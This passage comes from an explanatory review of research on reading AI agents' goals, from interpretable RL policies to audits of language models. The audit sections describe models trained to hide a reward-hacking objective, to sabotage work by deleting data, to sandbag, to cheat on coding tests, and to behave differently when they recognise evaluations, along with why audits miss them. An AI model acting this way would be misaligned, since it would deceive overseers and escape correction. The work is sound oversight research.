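| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −72 | −80 | 79 | −75 | 173 |
| Pendulum (holding a pendulum upright) | −191 | −323 | 56 | −854 | 388 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 241 | −57 | 55 | −150 | 270 |

The small trees do about as well as networks on the first three tasks, but much worse on LunarLander. Marton and colleagues think trees are better suited to environments made of distinct categories, such as walls and lava, than to environments based on physics. In one grid world with lava, SYMPOL's tree scored 0.953 and the network scored 0.760.

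Larger trees would not necessarily solve the problem. Each extra level doubles the maximum size, so a tree with seven levels of questions can have 255 parts and one with ten can have 2,047. The fitted trees for LunarLander were five times as large as SYMPOL's and still scored lower. Marton and colleagues say that an older method, VIPER, produces trees with about 1,000 parts, which suit automatic checking better than human reading.

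The agents built by Delfosse and colleagues did at least as well as ordinary networks on all nine Atari games tested. But these agents read the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of finding them on the screen, and people had chosen the relations between objects. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games. Much of the understanding of the game therefore came from concepts that people supplied rather than from the tree. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that mazes would need further concepts, such as paths.

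These researchers counted the parts of a tree and did not test readers, so less is known about how quickly readability declines. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants answered ten questions using decision trees and ten using a few key states that a Pac-Man agent tries to reach. They rated the key states higher, so a tree is not always the clearest explanation, even when people can read it.

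### Asking people what an agent values

When a policy is too large to read, researchers often show people selected moments of the agent's behavior instead. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose moments at which the agent's decision matters most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst expected returns:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the difference in value between its best and worst moves, so if the best is worth 50 points and the worst −10, the importance is 60. The program ran 50 simulations of each Pac-Man agent and kept five clips of 40 steps. Participants who saw these clips and then chose an agent to play on their behalf picked the better one significantly more often than those who saw random clips or the agent's first few clips. However, the agents differed in skill, so the study tested whether people can judge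 an agent's competence, not its goals.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues also asked participants to describe each agent's strategy. Those who saw important and varied clips did better at both tasks than those who saw typical ones. Adding saliency maps mostly made no significant difference.

Which agent is better depends on the intended goal. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), an agent that hunted ghosts averaged 2,036 points and survived for 708 steps, while one that feared ghosts averaged 944 points and survived for 6,490 steps.

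Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of whether people can name an agent's priorities, reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play Pac-Man, each with different rewards. For example, the driving agent "Fast and Furious" earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people judged the drivers and 159 judged the Pac-Man agents. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

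Some participants also saw a reward decomposition, a bar chart showing the amount of each kind of reward the agent expected. Septon and colleagues had built the agents to predict each kind separately and choose the action with the highest total. If an agent expects 6 from speed, 1 from lane changes and 2 from the right-hand lane, the chart shows that speed contributes most to the total of 9.

The charts significantly improved people's answers in both environments, while choosing important moments helped overall only in Pac-Man. The table shows two hard cases, in which the agent's preference was slight.

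| What participants saw | Knew that Fast and Furious preferred speed to lane changes | Knew that a Pac-Man agent preferred ghosts to ordinary pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| Important clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with charts | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments with charts | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, random guessing would be right a third of the time. Most of these groups did worse, which suggests that what they saw misled them. The groups were small, though, and the true rate behind the 55% could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 69%. On the highway, participants were about equally confident whatever they had seen, so their confidence did not indicate whether they understood the agent. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar gap among 20 participants, who answered more questions correctly with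 a new kind of summary but showed little preference for it.

The charts also have a limitation that this study could not reveal. They show how much of each reward the agent expects, using categories its designers chose. An agent trained in the corridor might expect the coin reward whenever it moves right, even when the coin is on its left. Its chart would then show a tall bar for "coin" while the agent walked away from the coin, and a participant would reasonably conclude that the agent was seeking it.

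### Predicting moves and naming priorities

Other researchers have asked people to predict an agent's next move. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants could match saliency maps to the Pac-Man scenes they came from. But Huber and colleagues report that neither this study nor a later one by Anderson and colleagues found that the maps clearly helped people predict actions. In the later study, reward decomposition significantly improved how well participants understood the agent in retrospect, while saliency maps had only a marginal effect (p = 0.086).

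These results suggest that people can learn something about an agent's priorities from an explanation designed to show them. The studies used different agents and questions, so their success rates cannot show whether naming priorities is easier than predicting moves. Septon and colleagues also did not test an agent that had competently learned an unintended goal. They treated the priorities they had rewarded as the driving agents' correct priorities.

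*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) comes closer to testing whether people can detect a wrong rule. Participants watched an agent play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. The agent relied on green "hint" pixels. From ordinary video, 67.7% of participants thought it mainly used the ball. When they also saw saliency maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. This fault was unusually easy to see because a good player has no reason to look at those pixels. In Pong, a map that highlighted the opponent's paddle looked normal, since watching the paddle is a sensible way to play.

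## Audits and observations of language models

Septon and colleagues could chart a driving agent's priorities because they had given it three kinds of reward. Nobody has a comparable list of rewards for a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, and then to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward comes from a reward model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

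A language model gets a new task with each prompt, unlike a maze agent, which has the same task in every episode. Its developers want it to do all these tasks well and to behave in ways that no reward measures directly, such as not misleading a user who would never notice. In a single answer, the model may pursue the goal in the prompt, follow associations from its training text, and aim for whatever its graders liked.

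The reward may also explain less about a language model than about an agent trained from scratch. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a small language model through reinforcement learning on math problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Training mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps. When they strengthened those features in the original model, the share of problems it answered correctly and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. In a similar model, they picked out 29 problems that it got right only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each, the earlier version solved all 29 at least once.

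If this holds more widely, many of a model's tendencies formed before it was trained on its reward, and we can learn little about them from knowing the reward. But these models were very small and were trained on one kind of task, and longer training improved their math as well as their formatting. Over a long training run, the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied also became much more responsive to a grader's preferences.

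### A language model in a grid world

Researchers can avoid the difficulty of stating a language model's goal by giving it a simple one in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, to walk to a goal square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes without loops.

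In the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in the largest. The share fell from 100% on open floors to two thirds in mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore did not simply head for one corner, as the maze mouse did.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of its mistaken moves in these grids, 75% led toward the key, moderately more than the roughly half of all moves that lead toward any given object in open space. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in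 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model associates keys with progress in games. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to hoard keys because it was rewarded for opening chests. Nobody had rewarded the language model for anything in these grids, so its attraction to keys probably came from its earlier training. An observer who knew only the prompt would predict most of the model's moves correctly but miss the influence of the keys.

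### Telling a mistaken belief from a different goal

A model that moves left when the goal is on the right may have a false belief about where the goal is, plan badly, or be pursuing something on the left. An observer who can read its beliefs can narrow down the explanation. If its activations represent the goal as being on the left, it is behaving like the mistaken coin-seeker in the corridor, and correcting that belief should make it move right. If they represent the goal as being on the right, a false belief about the goal's position doesn't explain the behavior. The observer can then move the key, for example, to test whether the model was pursuing it. Bellot and colleagues could predict so little about their medical system because they assumed an observer without this kind of access to its beliefs.

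Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode the model's internal map of the grid from its activations just before it began to reason. Given a square's coordinates, a probe classified the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70% of squares overall and 75.7% in 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right for only 39.1%. The decoded maps were imprecise, with several squares around the goal often labeled as the goal, but the square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one.

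The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This share was 88.4% in fairly open grids and 37.4% in mazes without loops.

The decoded maps do not establish that more than half of the model's mistakes came from false beliefs. Some mistaken moves will be optimal on a wrong map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Some errors on the map also come from the probe rather than the model. When Arghal and colleagues counted all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% in the real grid. If the decoded map were exactly what the model believed and acted on, more moves should be optimal on it than in the real grid. They got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this makes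 it easier for any move to count as optimal.

To test whether the model uses the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Editing a single layer had no effect at the text positions where the probes had read the map. The model's choices changed only when the researchers edited all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid itself or immediately before the move. They therefore could not show that the map affects behavior at the positions where the probes had read it.

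They had less success decoding the model's plans. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. It got all of the next five moves right at most 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the activations contained some information about later moves. In Sokoban, a predictor that saw MuZero's plan got five moves right 87% of the time. The decoded map also became less accurate after the model reasoned, falling from 75% of squares correct to 60%. An observer would therefore need to decode the model's beliefs before it reasons and its next move afterward.

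### Searching for a hidden objective

Nobody knew the true cause of GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes, so Arghal and colleagues could not check their interpretation against it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game, in which one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective and others try to find it.

Their model's objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, whether or not users would want it. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend movies. Then they trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide why it did so. According to the documents, reward models also give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws, so the objective itself gave the model a reason to conceal it.

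The researchers left a few biases out of the second stage, and the model exploited those too. This is evidence of an objective by Bennett's standard, because one aim explains behaviors that the second stage did not train separately.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, examined the network with sparse autoencoders and tried to elicit information the model would not normally disclose. One method was to have the model write the user's next message, since it had learned to withhold that information only when answering as the assistant. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much each kind of access contributed.

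Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the same task to AI agents. One agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents' success depended mainly on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. Anthropic had used this task to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

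Searching the training data was unusually effective here because the data included documents that explicitly described the biases. Goals that arise by misgeneralization are not necessarily described in the training data. For example, someone who searched CoinRun's training levels would find coins only at the right-hand end, and no instruction to go right.

### Finding the habits but not the objective

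Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and trained it more heavily not to reveal its secret. Marks and colleagues had got their model to reveal something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts by having it write the user's messages, and in 11.4% by having it complete a text about "the assistant". Both methods almost always failed on the new model. Automated interrogators also failed, even when they were given the secret.

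Sheshadri and colleagues got a more promising result with a sparse autoencoder. They found a feature that was active when the model recommended movies, wrote needless decimals or urged users to vote. The same feature was active on the invented documents, so the model had apparently linked these habits to the documents' descriptions of reward models. But in the original Llama model, the feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

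*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another test of the same model. The researchers had trained hundreds of copies of Llama, each with a known quirk, such as playing down fire risks, and then trained a single add-on to the weights that makes each copy describe its own quirk. With this add-on, the model with the hidden objective reported 16 of its 52 behaviors across 100 general questions, compared with 2 without it. None of its answers stated that it was aiming for high scores from reward models.

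This may be partly because the add-on had learned to report one behavior per copy. A developer who relied on these reports could correct 16 behaviors but leave in place the objective that connects them. The model might then exploit the next bias it learned about.

### Success rates in larger audits

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared auditing methods on 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess to it. Some behaviors are habits, such as flattering the user, and others are closer to goals, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and another model judged whether any was right.

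| What the agent had, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Edited activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A second model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| The add-on from Shenoy and colleagues | 59% |

Shenoy and colleagues reported the last figure using the same procedure, so the add-on's advantage over the best method that needs no access to the network is small at most. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved this kind of add-on by averaging the weights of pairs of trained copies to create extra examples with both copies' quirks. The improved add-on correctly described the hidden behavior of AuditBench models 4.7 percentage points more often.

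The agent's success rate varied widely between models. Across all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and on these models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or edit activations helped with the easier models but, on average, made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

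Useful evidence did not always lead the auditing agent to the right answer. One hidden behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. In a model with this behavior, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never formed the right hypothesis. Human observers of the maze mouse would have been in the same position if they had not thought to move the cheese.

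The answers used to score these audits may also be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, succeeded on all seven AuditBench models on which it was tried. The researchers had started with 13 models but excluded six that failed a screening test. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior in response to more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An audit of a model like those six may therefore fail because there is little of the documented behavior to find.

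*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic version of the game, run by developers. They trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. A human auditor received these and two harmless versions, along with about 2,100 conversations from an automated auditor. He classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own report flagged only one saboteur. It had detected clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of them.

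Treutlein and colleagues did not train these models to notice audits or hide from them. In an earlier game, ten methods failed to reliably identify models that hid their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. The add-on from Shenoy and colleagues later gave a weak signal. 33.0% of those models' answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not behave this way.

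### Whether passing tests can single out an aligned model

A model that can recognize an audit could behave well only while it lasts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite set of tests can then establish that a model is aligned. The argument writes a policy as π_θ(a | h, z). Here h is the conversation so far, and z is anything the model can notice that is correlated with being in a test. The hypothesis θ specifies how the model would behave in every conversation, perhaps because of some goal. The theorem makes three assumptions:

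- The evaluator observes only a finite set of conversations.
- A policy may depend on z.
- Two hypotheses, θ and θ′, imply the same behavior in all those conversations but different behavior elsewhere.

To prove the theorem, Santos-Grueiro calculates how likely each test conversation is:

P_θ(h) = Σ P(z | test) · Π P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) · π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z)

The sum runs over the possible signals z, and the product runs over the turns of the conversation. The evaluator's messages oᵢ do not depend on θ, and by assumption the model's replies aᵢ have the same probabilities under θ and θ′. Every test result is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, so no analysis of the results can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro calls such hypotheses normatively indistinguishable.

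The proof is correct, but its third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The assumption can hold even if the model doesn't recognize tests. For example, an evaluator who always puts the coin on the right can't distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right".

A model's ability to recognize tests matters because it makes random sampling unreliable. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on a thousand situations drawn at random from real use, and the model never fails. If the model cannot tell that it is being tested, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of real situations, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If it can tell, the same thousand successes put no limit on how often it fails in real use.

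The first assumption holds for every real evaluator. The third is easy to satisfy in theory, because a large network could behave in almost any way outside the tests, but training may be very unlikely to produce most of those networks. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 50% chance that a model is aligned, 45% that it misbehaves openly and 5% that it behaves well only in tests. Passing the tests rules out open misbehavior and raises the chance that the model is aligned to 50/55, or 91%. The theorem implies only that an aligned model remains ten times as likely as one that behaves well just in tests. The evaluator has to estimate that ratio from other information, such as knowledge of how training works.

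Santos-Grueiro also limits how far a model's behavior can differ between tests and real use. If both are equally likely beforehand, the difference in the probability of any action is at most

√(2 · I(Z; R))

where I(Z; R) is the information that the signal gives about whether the model is in a test. For example, a signal that lets a model guess correctly 55% of the time carries about 0.005 units of information, so the difference is at most 0.1. This gives evaluators a reason to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. But the limit applies to averages, and a 10% chance of a disastrous action would still be far too high.

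In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails stood beside the safe path in every test episode but in only half of the later ones, so their absence was a clear sign that the agent was not being tested. One policy was to avoid the lava whether or not there were guardrails, while another was to take a dangerous shortcut when there were none. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In the later episodes, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

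Santos-Grueiro's demonstration with a language model is less convincing. A small Llama model learned to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced real use. It did so perfectly with the original wording but was right only 15.9% of the time when the wording changed. In most of those cases, it gave neither answer. The model had learned to respond to particular phrases, so an evaluator who reworded the instructions would have noticed a problem.

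### Whether models recognize tests

The theorem's second assumption is plausible for current models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

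A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits hardly affected the answers. The theorem concerns models that act on what they notice, and we don't yet know how common these are.

A model's activations might reveal that it has recognized an evaluation even when its output doesn't show it. To test this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tried to use earlier activations to predict whether the symbol would appear. They used ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations, but none consistently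 did better than chance.

The symbol is an imperfect guide, however. The model used it in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and in 14.8% of ordinary conversations. The model seems to have learned to recognize exam questions much better than safety tests. That should be comparatively easy to detect, so the failure of these methods is a bad sign for harder cases.

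### When training removes the written evidence

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to find out why a model acted as it did. Donnelly and colleagues showed that training can make this evidence less reliable. They trained a Qwen model to prefer versions of its reasoning from which another model had deleted any mention of evaluation. Before this training, the model remarked that it seemed to be answering a test question on 34.5% of MMLU questions. Afterward it did so on only 17.0%, yet it put the symbol in nearly all of its answers.

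The model would seem to notice these tests half as often as before if we judged only by its reasoning. The training discouraged text about evaluation, and a model can avoid writing such text either by not noticing evaluations or by not mentioning them. The researchers produced this effect on purpose, so the result does not show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

### Turning activations into text

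If a model's written reasoning can become misleading, developers need other evidence. One possible source is the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether these descriptions could reveal that a model had information it had not stated, had followed a misleading hint, or had made something up without saying so. Using several layers and text positions improved the results, and further changes reduced the number of false claims. With longer training, all the scores rose at first, but some of the auditing scores later fell.

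*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description can identify an internal state without explaining it. An autoencoder is trained to produce descriptions from which the original activations can be recovered, and a description could meet that standard without giving the true reason for the model's behavior. In the corridor, "the coin is on the right" and "the agent is about to go right" would identify the same activations in every training episode. A researcher would still have to move the coin to find out which description was correct.
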